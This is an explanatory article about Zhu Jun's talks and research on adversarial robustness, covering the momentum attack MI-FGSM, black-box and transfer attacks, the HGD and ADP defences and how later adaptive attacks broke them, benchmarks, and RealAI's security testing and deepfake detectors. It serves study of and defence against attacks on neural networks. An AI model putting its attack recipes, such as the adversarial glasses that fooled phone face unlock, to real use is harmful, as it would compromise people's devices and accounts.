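# Zhu Jun's talks on adversarial robustness, trustworthy AI and large-model security

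## Who Zhu Jun is, where he speaks, and what an adversarial example is

Zhu Jun (朱军) is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. His field is machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. He often lectures on a weakness of neural networks, the layered statistical models behind image recognition and chatbots. A small, deliberate change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, can make a network give a wrong answer with great confidence. Zhu also co-founded two companies, RealAI (瑞莱智慧), which works on AI security, and ShengShu (生数科技), which makes a video generator.

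He earned all three of his degrees at Tsinghua, in 2005, 2007 and 2009. His doctoral adviser was Zhang Bo (张钹), a senior figure in Chinese AI research who later became his co-author. According to his own biography, *Jun Zhu*, he spent about three years at Microsoft Research Asia during his studies, began post-doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon University in 2009, and returned to Tsinghua in September 2011. He has held the university's Bosch AI professorship since 2022, and his Tsinghua homepage also lists him as director of the Tsinghua-Bosch Joint Center for Machine Learning. His newest post is associate dean of Wuqiong College, Tsinghua's AI college, according to a 2026 speaker profile from Tsinghua PBCSF, the university's finance school.

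Zhu trained in probabilistic machine learning and published a Chinese textbook on it in July 2023. Researchers in this tradition want a model to give an answer and an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right, and to revise that estimate given new evidence. This background helps explain his interest in adversarial attacks, since a successful attack can make a model assign a very high probability to a wrong answer.

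Zhu's company roles are harder to document than his academic ones. He mentions neither firm in his biography or on his homepage. The user-edited encyclopedia Baidu Baike, in its entry *朱軍*, lists him as RealAI's chief scientist. RealAI's link to Tsinghua is better documented. China Daily (2021) described a RealAI security platform that had the university's technical support and drew on Zhang Bo's theory of "third-generation AI". So Zhu has a commercial interest in remedies for the weakness he warns about as a scholar.

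Other people also speak for Zhu's circle, and their statements do not necessarily represent his views. They include Zhang Bo; Su Hang (苏航), who has written with both Zhu and Zhang; Tian Tian (田天), RealAI's chief executive; and Dong Yinpeng (董胤蓬), Zhu's former doctoral student. Zhu supervised Dong's 2021 thesis, *深度学习的对抗攻击与鲁棒性测评* ("Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning"), and Zhang was on the examining committee. Dong now lectures on the subject himself, and gave a talk at Tsinghua in 2024 titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

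The Chinese phrase 人工智能安全, translated here as "AI security", uses the word *anquan*, which means both security, or protection against attackers, and safety, meaning that the system does no harm on its own. Translators often use both English words, as in the "China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework", a set of company pledges that Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) covered in its account of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Adversarial examples involve both security and safety, because an attacker uses them to exploit a fragility the model already has.

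### The talks on record

The China Computer Federation, a professional society, named Zhu a Distinguished Speaker in 2018, 2019 and 2020, so he has certainly given more talks than the three in the table. For each of those three, a public page names him as the speaker.

| Date | Venue | Title | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Workshop on Socially Responsible Machine Learning, International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) | *Understand and Benchmark Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning* | Title only |
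| 2022 (video posted 6 December) | Responsible AI workshop, Microsoft Research Summit | *On the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning* | Abstract and a video of just under 40 minutes |
| 17–20 May 2026 | Tsinghua PBCSF Global Finance Forum, Chengdu | None on record | Speaker profile |

In the abstract of *On the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning* (2022), Zhu warned of "serious risk to safety-critical applications" and said he would cover recent work on attack and defence, "including theory, algorithms and benchmarks". His ICML talk, *Understand and Benchmark Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning*, has no abstract, but its title suggests the same interest in benchmarking.

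The finance forum is the weakest entry because nothing connects Zhu's appearance there with adversarial robustness. Its organisers profiled Zhu the computer scientist among the speakers, but there is no record of his topic. Tsinghua PBCSF's *Final Agenda* (2026) lists a "ZHU Jun, Chairman" as a potential panellist on capital markets, but he is probably a different person with the same name. Tsinghua PBCSF named five panellists and a moderator in its report on the forum's session about AI and the digital economy, and Zhu was not among them.

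### Adversarial examples from the beginning

In Tsinghua University's *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (for Deep Learning)* (2026), Zhu's group defines adversarial examples as inputs that are made by "adding human-imperceptible noises to real examples" and that make a model's output inaccurate. The word "noise" is slightly misleading, because the attacker calculates the change rather than making it at random.

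A Chinese review, *面向深度学习系统的对抗样本攻击与防御* (2018) ("Adversarial-Example Attacks and Defences for Deep Learning Systems"), credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples in image classifiers in 2013. Researchers then found them in speech recognition, text processing, malware detection and self-driving. The review separates untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, from targeted ones, where the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance.

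The finding was odd because the classifiers were otherwise so good. Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020), in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the Third Generation of Artificial Intelligence"), recall that by 2015 a Microsoft network misclassified 3.57% of the pictures in the standard ImageNet test, against 5.1% for people. Those pictures were ordinary photographs. A model can do very well on them and still have very poor adversarial robustness, which is how well it keeps giving correct answers on adversarial examples. This gap has persisted through several generations of networks, and Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *工程系统深度神经网络鲁棒性* ("Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Engineering Systems"), still count it among the main obstacles to using AI in engineering.

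Why should such a tiny change matter? One proposed explanation needs only multiplication and addition. Take the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A score s above zero means "cat" and a score below zero means "not a cat". In this example, the picture has 100 by 100 grey pixels, so n is 10,000, and brightness ranges from 0 for black to 1 for white. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, so turning one pixel from black to white changes the score by only 0.01.

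Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so 10,000 of them lower it by 2.

Whether a change of 2 in the score is large depends on the scale. Many classifiers turn the score s into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A picture with a score of +1 then has a 73% probability of "cat". The attack lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 27%.

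Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.02, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of the attacker's shift. A classifier can therefore tolerate the grain of a cheap camera and still fail against a calculated pattern that is just as faint.

The shift grows with the size of the picture. At 200 by 200 pixels and the same weights, it is 8. Weights may get smaller as the number of inputs grows, but even if they halve to 0.005, which keeps the sum of their squares at 1, the shift is 4, twice the shift for the smaller picture.

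The 2018 review lists linearity and the large number of inputs as possible causes, but also faults in training and extreme *non*linearity, which is close to the opposite of linearity. The arithmetic proves that linearity is enough to produce the effect, but not that it is the whole reason real networks fail.

### The momentum method and the Alps

Over a small enough change in its input, a neural network behaves nearly like a weighted sum, with the gradient in place of the weights. The attacker takes the gradient of the loss J, a number that is large when the network's answer is far from the correct label. For each pixel, the gradient ∇J gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The simplest attack calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss.

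One big step is crude, because the gradient changes as the picture changes. An attacker can take several small steps instead and recalculate each time, but then the direction may flip back and forth. Zhu's group added a memory of earlier steps. The result is the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM, and each step has two lines:

g(t+1) = μ·g(t) + ∇J/‖∇J‖₁

x(t+1) = x(t) + α·sign(g(t+1))

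- x(t) is the picture after t steps, and x(0) is the original.
- ∇J is the gradient of the loss at x(t), and ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all its entries. Dividing by that sum puts every step on the same scale, so that one very steep step cannot drown out the rest.
- g(t) is the running total of directions so far. It starts at zero.
- μ sets how much of the old total carries over. At 0 the method has no memory; at 1 every earlier step counts in full.
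- sign keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, and α is the distance that each pixel then moves.

If μ is 1 and a pixel's scaled gradient is +3 at the first step, +2 at the second and −1 at the third, the running total goes 3, 5, 4. It stays positive, so the pixel gets brighter at all three steps. Without the memory, the third step would have undone the second. Ten steps with α at 0.002 can move a pixel by at most 0.02.

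Zhang, Zhu and Su demonstrate this on a photograph of the Alps. Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, classified the original correctly with 94.39% confidence. After ten steps of MI-FGSM, the picture looked the same to a person, but the network classified it as a dog with 99.99% confidence.

The second percentage is more troubling. The network was more confident about the dog than it had been about the mountains, so an operator who discarded low-confidence answers would have kept the wrong answer. Still, this is one picture, chosen to make a point. It shows that such failures exist and how extreme they can get. Measuring how often they happen requires tests on thousands of images.

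### Attacking a model from outside

MI-FGSM as described requires the attacker to calculate ∇J, and for that they need the network itself. This makes it a white-box attack. According to Ying's lecture slides, *深度学习的安全与隐私* ("Security and Privacy of Deep Learning"), a white-box attacker has the model's structure, its parameters and some information about its training data, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs through an interface and see the outputs.

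Most commercial systems are black boxes to outsiders, but an attacker can get around this in two ways. The slower way is to estimate the gradient by trial. The attacker brightens one pixel slightly, submits the picture, sees how the score changes, and repeats this for each pixel. For the 10,000-pixel picture, that takes about 10,000 queries per step, or 100,000 for a ten-step attack. Cleverer sampling reduces the number, but the operator may still notice the traffic.

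The other way doesn't require querying the target while building the example. The attacker makes a white-box attack on a different model, one they have trained or downloaded, and sends the resulting picture to the target. This works because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability.

The linear classifier helps explain why. Suppose the attacker's substitute and the target both have weights of size 0.01, but the signs agree on only some of the pixels. The attack pushes the target's score in the intended direction on those pixels and in the opposite direction on the rest, so if the signs agree on a share p of the pixels, the score moves by 2 × (2p − 1). Agreement on 75% of the pixels gives a shift of 1, half the full effect. Even 60% gives 0.4, which is twenty times what random noise achieves. At 50%, the level expected by chance, the shift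 is zero. Models that have learned the same task from similar photographs can be expected to agree more than chance, so a substitute doesn't have to match the target very closely to be useful.

Momentum can also help an attack work on other networks, because a direction that persists over many steps is more likely to reflect something those networks have learned too. An attack that follows every change in one network's gradient is liable to exploit quirks that only that network has.

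How well an attack transfers varies with the pair of models, but Zhang and colleagues call transfer a strong effect and a serious hazard for systems in use. Huawei's *AI安全白皮书* ("AI Security White Paper") makes the same judgement and also applies it to attacks that corrupt the training data. A company that runs an image classifier can therefore make an attack harder by keeping the parameters secret, but can't rule it out.

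## The robustness lectures and the argument for third-generation AI

Secrecy alone can't protect a model, so a defender has to change the model or the pictures that reach it. Zhu also lectures on these defences. He names no specific papers in his Microsoft abstract or the title of his ICML talk, so the best guide to both talks is the work his group had published by then, especially two defences, HGD and ADP, and a large comparison of image classifiers.

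### HGD: cleaning the picture first

One natural defence is a denoiser, a network that takes the attacked picture and produces an estimate x̂ of the original x. Denoisers usually learn by making the pixels of x̂ as close as possible to those of x. Liao, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2017) found in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* that this hardly helps. Attacks that moved each pixel by at most 4 of the 256 grey levels cut the accuracy of Inception v3 from 76.7% to 14.5%, and a pixel-based denoiser raised it only to 20.0%. The denoiser removed much of the attack, but what remained grew from layer to layer until, at the top of the network, it was almost as large as it would have been without the denoiser.

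Their remedy was to measure the error near the top of the classifier instead of at the pixels. The contest report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), gives the loss as

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

where f_l is the output of a chosen high layer l. The denoiser learns to make the classifier respond to the cleaned picture as it would to the original, hence the name high-level representation guided denoiser, or HGD. The best-balanced version restored accuracy to 75.2% in the same test, and it needed only 30,000 clean pictures for training. Oddly, its output contained *more* pixel noise than the attacked picture. HGD removes part of the attack and adds a counter-pattern of its own.

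HGD won the defence contest at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The organisers ran defences from 107 teams against 156 attacks submitted by entrants. HGD scored 0.953, against 0.924 for the runner-up, and took less than half the time. The group's momentum attack won the attack side of the competition.

Liao and colleagues called some of their tests "white-box", but according to a footnote, the attacker in those tests knew only about the classifier, not the denoiser. In April 2018 Athalye and Carlini, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, treated the denoiser and classifier as one network and calculated the gradient through both. A standard attack then cut accuracy to 0%, again with changes of about 4 grey levels, and it could produce any wrong label the attacker chose. HGD does work against attackers who don't suspect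 it, but Athalye and Carlini point out that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

### ADP: making networks disagree

Another option is to average the outputs of several networks, called an ensemble. This does little if an adversarial example made for one network also fools the others. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, a paper from Zhu's group, tried to reduce that transfer by training the networks to disagree. They could not simply ask for different answers, because that would ruin accuracy, so they asked for disagreement about the *wrong* labels only. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, minimises

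Σₖ CEₖ − α·H(F) − β·log det(MᵀM)

- CEₖ is the ordinary loss of network k, which is small when that network gives the correct label a high probability.
- F is the average prediction, and H(F) is its entropy, which rises as the probability spreads over more labels.
- M has one column for each network. The column holds its probabilities for the wrong labels, scaled to length 1.
- det(MᵀM) measures diversity. It is 1 when the columns are at right angles and 0 when two of them are the same.
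- α and β set the weight of the two extra terms.

Suppose three networks classify a picture of a dog, with ten possible labels. Each gives "dog" a probability of 0.7. The first spreads the remaining 0.3 over car, frog and ship, the second over plane, truck and cat, and the third over bird, deer and horse. All three are right, and their diversity is at its maximum. A change to the picture that pushes the first network towards "ship" should then have less effect on the other two.

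The entropy term is essential. Pang and colleagues proved that without it (α = 0), the best solution gives the correct label a probability of 1, which leaves no probability for the networks to distribute differently among the wrong labels.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, ADP raised the accuracy of a three-network ensemble under one ten-step attack from 23.4% to 48.4%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose slightly. But ten steps were too few to test the defence properly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) started from the same trained networks and tripled the step size, which cut accuracy under attack from 48% to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and with three attempts per picture to 7%. They then added an attack that starts from a heavily distorted picture the ensemble already gets wrong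 and works back towards the original. After a few repeats, accuracy was 0%.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined. Pang Tianyu (庞天宇), Zhu's student and the lead author on ADP, was first author of the papers behind three of them. One of the three, a new training loss from a paper Zhu co-wrote, kept under 0.5% accuracy when attacked. Tramèr and colleagues conclude only that nobody had tested the underlying ideas hard enough to tell whether they have merit.

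### The 2020 benchmark

Zhu's group had reached a similar view of its field. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 15 attacks against 16 models, half trained on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet. Zhu was the last author of the paper, which was presented in 2020, and one co-author was a RealAI employee. It plotted each model's accuracy under each attack against the size of the permitted change, and again against the number of steps or queries. A single score can mislead because the curves cross. One leading model did better than another when changes were small and worse when they were large.

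These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white.

| Model | Unaltered pictures | One-step attack (FGSM) | Many-step attack (BIM) | Query-only attack (NATTACK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (PGD-AT) | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 48.6% |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% |
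| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 31.2% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Random noise inside the network (RSE) | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 48.6% |
| ADP | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 2.4% |

The main finding is that adversarial training works best. The developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the right answers for the attacked pictures, so that it learns to minimise the loss on the worst picture within the permitted change. This takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures. Random noise gives decent protection against attackers who can only send queries, because inconsistent answers spoil their estimate of the gradient. The group's momentum attack transferred better than the simpler many-step attack on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

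The ADP row shows why defences need a common test. ADP ties with PGD-AT at 56.0% under the one-step attack, but keeps a quarter as much accuracy under the many-step attack. Researchers who choose their own attacks can therefore overstate a defence's strength without meaning to. Training details also affect comparisons. In his slides, *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, Pang describes three papers that disagreed about whether TRADES beats PGD-AT. He concludes that all three were right because they had used slightly different values for weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small.

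*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard to deal with this problem. It scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. However, Tramèr and colleagues argue that the strongest attacks must be tailored to each defence and cannot be automated. A leaderboard score is therefore best read as an upper limit on robustness.

Zhu's group later built a larger benchmark, ARES-Bench, which covers natural changes to images as well as deliberate ones. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) describes it. The group's *Competition on robust deep learning* (2023), by Dong, Liu and colleagues, discusses contests as a way to encourage research.

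### Three generations of AI

By 2020 the group had developed one of the best-known attacks and a careful benchmark, but its own defences had failed under stronger attacks. That year, Zhang Bo, Zhu and Su Hang published their case for third-generation AI.

Zhang and colleagues divide the history of the field into two generations. The first relied on knowledge that people wrote down as symbols and rules. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, drew its rules from 700,000 games by masters. People can follow the reasoning of such systems, but collecting the knowledge takes great effort, and the methods suit tidy problems with complete information. The second generation learns from data, mainly with neural networks. Both generations use algorithms and computing power, which the first combined with knowledge and the second with data. Third-generation AI would use all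 four, with the goal of being robust and explainable.

Their explanation of why networks are fragile starts from three assumptions in the theory of learning:

- The choice of loss function and network structure does not depend on the data.
- The number of training examples is very large, tending to infinity.
- The examples are complete and free of noise.

If all three hold, what the network learns approaches the true relation between inputs and answers. But real data are incomplete and noisy, so a network that is too simple misses the pattern and one that is too complex learns the noise. As a second cause, Zhang and colleagues add that networks pick up recurring fragments instead of meaningful parts. They point to one unit in the VGG-16 network that responded strongly to a detail of a bird's head and just as strongly to adversarial pictures of people, beer bottles and horses. The network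 classified these pictures as birds.

They propose two ways forward. The *dual-space* design copies the division they see in the brain between perception and reasoning. One part handles images and sound as vectors, or lists of numbers, and another handles symbols. The hard step is "raising" vectors into symbols, so that the system recognises legs, a head and a tail and combines them to identify a dog. They take lessons for the reasoning part from Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, which scored evidence for about 100 candidate answers to each question. They also want the system to act in its environment and learn by trial and error, because they doubt anyone could learn a concept like "eating" from the senses alone.

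The *single-space* design keeps deep learning and turns symbols into vectors. Similar words get nearby vectors, which a network processes alongside images. HGD and ADP belong here, as attempts to repair deep learning from within. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, as of 2020, multiple-choice accuracy on a task combining textbook passages with diagrams was only slightly better than guessing. Their final, *three-space* design combines the two, with a layer of partly meaningful vectors between raw features and symbols. They recommend pursuing both routes because they aren't sure that either will work.

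Bayesian learning, Zhu's own field, is their example of how to put knowledge into a network. The learner starts with a probability p(h) for each hypothesis h, which expresses what it knows beforehand. After seeing data d it updates that probability and then lets every hypothesis contribute to the prediction of an unknown X:

p(h|d) = α·p(d|h)·p(h)

p(X|d) = Σ p(X|h)·p(h|d)

α only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two networks fit the training data, and the learner assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Given a picture of a mountain, the first network labels it "dog" with 99% confidence and the second with 5%. The combined confidence is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 61%, so an operator would have reason to doubt the label. The full sum can't be computed for a network with billions of possible settings, so much of the group's work concerns approximations. Zhu also helped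 develop a version called RegBayes, in which logical rules and other expert knowledge can constrain the result.

This defence depends on the hypotheses disagreeing. If the attack transfers and both networks classify the picture as "dog" with 99% confidence, so does their average. A Bayesian method represents uncertainty accurately only over the hypotheses it includes, and an attacker can look for a picture that they all misclassify.

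### Does fragility call for symbols?

Zhang and colleagues concede that most defences are developed by trial and error and that later attacks soon break many of them. They still present HGD and ADP as successes, and don't cite the earlier retests that had reduced the accuracy of both to 0%. They attribute the general failure largely to deep learning, which they say only fits functions and lacks human-like understanding, and conclude that combining data with knowledge will be an important route to robustness.

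The evidence that networks are fragile is overwhelming. The explanation based on the three assumptions is weaker, because the theory behind them concerns *average* error. A classifier that fails on one picture in a million has a very low average error, but an attacker who can search for that picture will still beat it. More and better data seem to help. Pang cites earlier work showing that a data set large enough for ordinary accuracy may be too small for robust accuracy. But this supports using more data, the second generation's remedy, at least as much as it supports using symbols.

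The last step, from missing understanding to a need for symbols, has the least support. The 2020 paper contains no experiment in which a system with symbolic knowledge resists attacks better than an adversarially trained network. Such a system might be more robust if it had to find legs, a head and a tail in the right places before answering "dog", because an attacker would have to fake all of them at once. But neural networks would still have to detect those parts, and the attacker could target the detectors. ADP also required the attacker to fool several networks at once, which turned out to be possible.

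On reasoning, the paper also claims that neither tradition alone can reach true human intelligence. Results from October 2026 count against this. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof. For Anthropic's refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. Language models turn words into vectors and process those vectors, so they succeeded by something like the single-space route, which Zhang and colleagues described as barely better than guesswork.

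The refutation weakens the argument that reasoning needs a separate symbolic system, but it leaves open what would make perception robust. A model could reason very well and still mistake a picture of the Alps for a dog. A proof has to be correct only once, and anyone can then check it, while an image classifier has to be right about every picture an attacker might construct.

### Where robustness stands

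Progress on image classification has been real but slow. In a copy of the RobustBench table from about 2024 on Carlini's website, the best CIFAR-10 model classified 93.27% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell by about 22 points, to 71.07%, under AutoAttack with changes of at most 8/255. Its developers had added 50 million synthetic images to the training data. Later entries may have scored higher, though *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on this part of the leaderboard and none is newer than 2024.

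Mid-sized networks do much worse. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares recent methods on one such network, and several from 2025 and 2026 keep only 48% to 50% accuracy on the same data set. The best results have come from adversarial training with larger networks and more data, not from symbolic knowledge.

Zhu's group has meanwhile tried a defence that changes the camera's view instead of the classifier. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), on which Zhu is a corresponding author, addresses adversarial patches, which are patterns that an attacker places on an object or a face. Its system, REIN-EAD, uses a movable camera. After each view, one network updates a running estimate of the scene and another chooses where to look next. An earlier version chose whichever move was expected to yield the most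 information immediately, and it often returned to places it had already seen. REIN-EAD instead plans over several moves, and it learns by trial and error, with a reward at each step for reducing its uncertainty and its errors.

Yang and colleagues report that their defence cuts the success rate of attacks by 95% across tasks that include face recognition and object detection for self-driving cars, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. A patch that had worked 80 times in 100 would now work four times. They also report good results against unfamiliar attacks and against attackers who know the defence. HGD and ADP also looked strong in their developers' tests, so outsiders still need to confirm the figure by trying to break the system.

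REIN-EAD takes up one part of the 2020 programme, learning through interaction with the environment, but has no symbolic component. It also needs a scene to explore, so it suits a robot that can move to get a better view of a suspicious object, but not a website that receives a single uploaded photograph.

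## RealAI, deepfakes and security testing

RealAI sells security tests in which its engineers attack a customer's model to find weak points before somebody else does. HGD and ADP failed this kind of test. The company started in July 2018 with backing from Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to 投中网's *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (2026) ("RealAI Completes Series B Funding of Several Hundred Million Yuan"). Tian Tian runs it, and Xiao Zihao (萧子豪) is a co-founder.

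It is unclear when Zhu was chief scientist, since Baidu Baike gives no years for the post. In July 2021, Ma (2021) gave that title to Zhang Bo in *基于第三代人工智能的DeepReal深度伪造内容检测平台推出* ("DeepReal Deepfake Detection Platform, Based on Third-Generation AI, Launched"). Zhang also headed the Tsinghua institute behind the company. He and Zhu may have held the post together or in turn. Zhu has also done research with Tian, and a paper they wrote together comes first in Baidu Baike's list of Zhu's main papers.

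### What the company sells

*人工智能安全框架（2020年）* ("AI Security Framework"; Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2020) describes RealAI's early products. RealSafe tests image-recognition models by attacking them with adversarial examples and measuring how well they resist. Free tools from Google, IBM, Baidu and the University of Tübingen could already do this in 2020, so RealAI was probably selling convenience and expertise more than a new capability.

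RealSafe also has a component that rebuilds each incoming image to destroy any adversarial pattern in it, the same idea HGD relied on. Wei and colleagues give no results for RealSafe against an attacker who knows about the component.

RealSecure is for organisations that want to train a model together without handing over their data. For example, a bank may know who repaid a loan, and an online shop may know what the same people bought. In *federated learning*, each organisation computes on its own machines and exchanges encrypted model parameters with the others instead of customer records. RealSecure's compiler saves programmers from writing separate code for each participant.

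Another technique in this field, secret sharing, lets organisations add up confidential numbers. For example, three lenders may want to know an applicant's total debt to them. One of them is owed 30,000 yuan. It splits that figure into random parts, say 12,000, 63,000 and −45,000, keeps one and sends one to each of the other lenders, who do the same. Each lender then announces the sum of the parts it holds. The three sums add up to the total debt, and no lender has disclosed its own figure.

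RealAI's deepfake detection service checks faces and voices for video sites, online forums and news organisations. It has brought the company more publicity than its other products have.

### A framework and a pair of glasses

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published the 2020 framework under the guidance of the industry ministry. RealAI is listed first among the participating organisations, ahead of Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360 and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The authors include Xiao, Zhu's student Dong Yinpeng, and Tang Jiayu (唐家渝), who was later named as a RealAI vice-president. Zhu is not an author.

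The framework sets out five levels of protection for companies to build up in order:

1. Design the system to be secure, for example through adversarial training.
2. Add outside protection, such as a filter for adversarial examples.
3. Have specialists monitor the system and respond to attacks.
4. Collect intelligence about new threats.
5. Trace attackers and take legal action against them.

Wei and colleagues thought that the technology of 2020 could support only the first two levels. They also found that deepfake detection had reached the market sooner than work on adversarial attacks and defences, even though a search in November 2020 turned up 17,370 papers on adversarial attacks and defences and 3,080 on deepfakes.

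RealAI, Baidu, Tencent and 360 helped write the framework, and their own products or research appear in it as examples. The framework is good evidence that RealAI had standing with the authorities, but not that its products work.

In January 2021, the company's researchers put on specially patterned glasses and tried to unlock 20 phones set up to recognize someone else's face. Kang (2021) reported in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* that they unlocked 19 of them within 15 minutes. All 19 were Android phones from the five biggest Chinese brands, ranging from cheap models to flagships. The only phone they failed to unlock was an iPhone 11. The team also passed the face checks of some government and financial apps, and opened a bank account online as the phone's owner.

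These are RealAI's own results, and it tested only one iPhone, which is too few to judge Apple by. Still, the test went further than the photograph of the Alps because it defeated products that people were using as locks. RealAI, which sells similar tools, advised adding a module that screens for adversarial examples.

### How a deepfake detector works

The usual deepfake detector is a neural network trained on faces labelled real or forged. It estimates the probability that a new face is forged. For video, it can score every frame and combine the scores, or check whether the face moves naturally between frames.

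In Xinmin Weekly (2023), Xiao said that RealAI's platform combines traces of editing, which differ from the marks a camera leaves, with behaviour that defies common sense, such as going a long time without blinking. Researchers elsewhere have tried more specialised clues. Face X-Ray, from Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia, looks for the boundary where a forger blended a new face into the picture. FakeCatcher, from Binghamton University and Intel, looks for the faint signal of a pulse in the skin.

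A detector that looks for a particular clue works only on forgeries that leave it. Face X-Ray looks for the seam that a face swap may leave, but a video generator that creates the whole frame leaves no such seam because it pastes nothing in. Wei and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that networks accurately detect only the kinds of forgery that resemble their training examples. Because a detector is an image classifier, a forger can also use adversarial examples against it.

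### DeepReal and the 99% figure

RealAI launched its DeepReal detector at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2021. According to Ma's launch report, it had "industrial-grade" performance and over 99% accuracy, both on academic data sets and on online images from popular tools such as the face-swapping app ZAO. DeepReal took 30 milliseconds per frame, or about 33 frames a second, which is fast enough to process ordinary video in real time.

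"Industrial-grade" is a sales term here, and Ma names no outside tester who confirmed the accuracy. Two years later Xiao gave a higher figure, 99.9% on public data sets. He said only that accuracy in real business use was among the best in the industry.

Even a detector that really is 99% accurate can raise mostly false alarms when forgeries are rare. If a website receives 100,000 videos, of which 100 are forged, a detector that correctly classifies 99% of the forgeries and 99% of the real videos will catch 99 forgeries but also flag 999 real videos. Only about one flagged video in eleven is then a forgery. A buyer therefore needs to know the rate of false alarms, and can't work it out from a single accuracy figure.

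Outside researchers have found much lower accuracy on harder material, though not in tests of DeepReal itself. In *面向人脸视频防伪检测的大规模中文数据测评基准* ("A Large-Scale Chinese Benchmark for Detecting Forged Face Videos"), Bei, Lou and colleagues assembled 434,727 samples and tested 16 detectors, including leading ones. Accuracy stayed below 85% on pictures alone and below 70% on pictures with sound. When they tested detectors on data from a different source, accuracy changed by 19.6% on average.

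In *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) made more than 60,000 forged images and 1,000 forged videos with nine commercial platforms open to ordinary customers. Existing detectors performed poorly on them. Live calls cause another difficulty, because noise suppression and compression alter the sounds that a detector examines. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) therefore built a 600-hour data set by sending speech through popular calling services.

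Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, wrote in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (2026) that deepfakes improved dramatically during 2025. Lyu warned, "Simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate."

At WAIC, Tian Tian called deepfakes a threat to police and court evidence and a possible weapon in disinformation wars between countries. He didn't mention pornography in the remarks that Ma quotes, although it made up 96% of deepfake videos online in December 2019, according to the framework his company had helped write. Tang Jiayu was more cautious about detection technology, listing new forgery methods, the messy conditions of the internet and structural flaws in the models among the obstacles. He advised regulators to set up specialist detection teams.

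Neither Ma nor the reports on RealAI's later detector quote Zhu. There is no known statement by Zhu about deepfakes, so Tian's warnings should not be attributed to him.

### From the World Internet Conference to RealBelieve

At the World Internet Conference later in 2021, RealAI presented a platform that combined attack and defence tools, private computing and deepfake detection. The conference calls the technologies "world-leading" and lists government, finance and critical infrastructure among the users, but provides no measurements.

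RealAI's next detector, RealBelieve, was for the general public and entered beta testing in June 2024. It scans web pages and video calls as users view them and warns them if it finds AI-generated content. Earlier tools generally required users to upload a file. In Sixth Tone's *China Has a Problem With AI Fraud*, Xiao said the company decided to make RealBelieve after OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in February 2024. Development took three months, mostly spent shrinking existing detectors to run on an ordinary computer.

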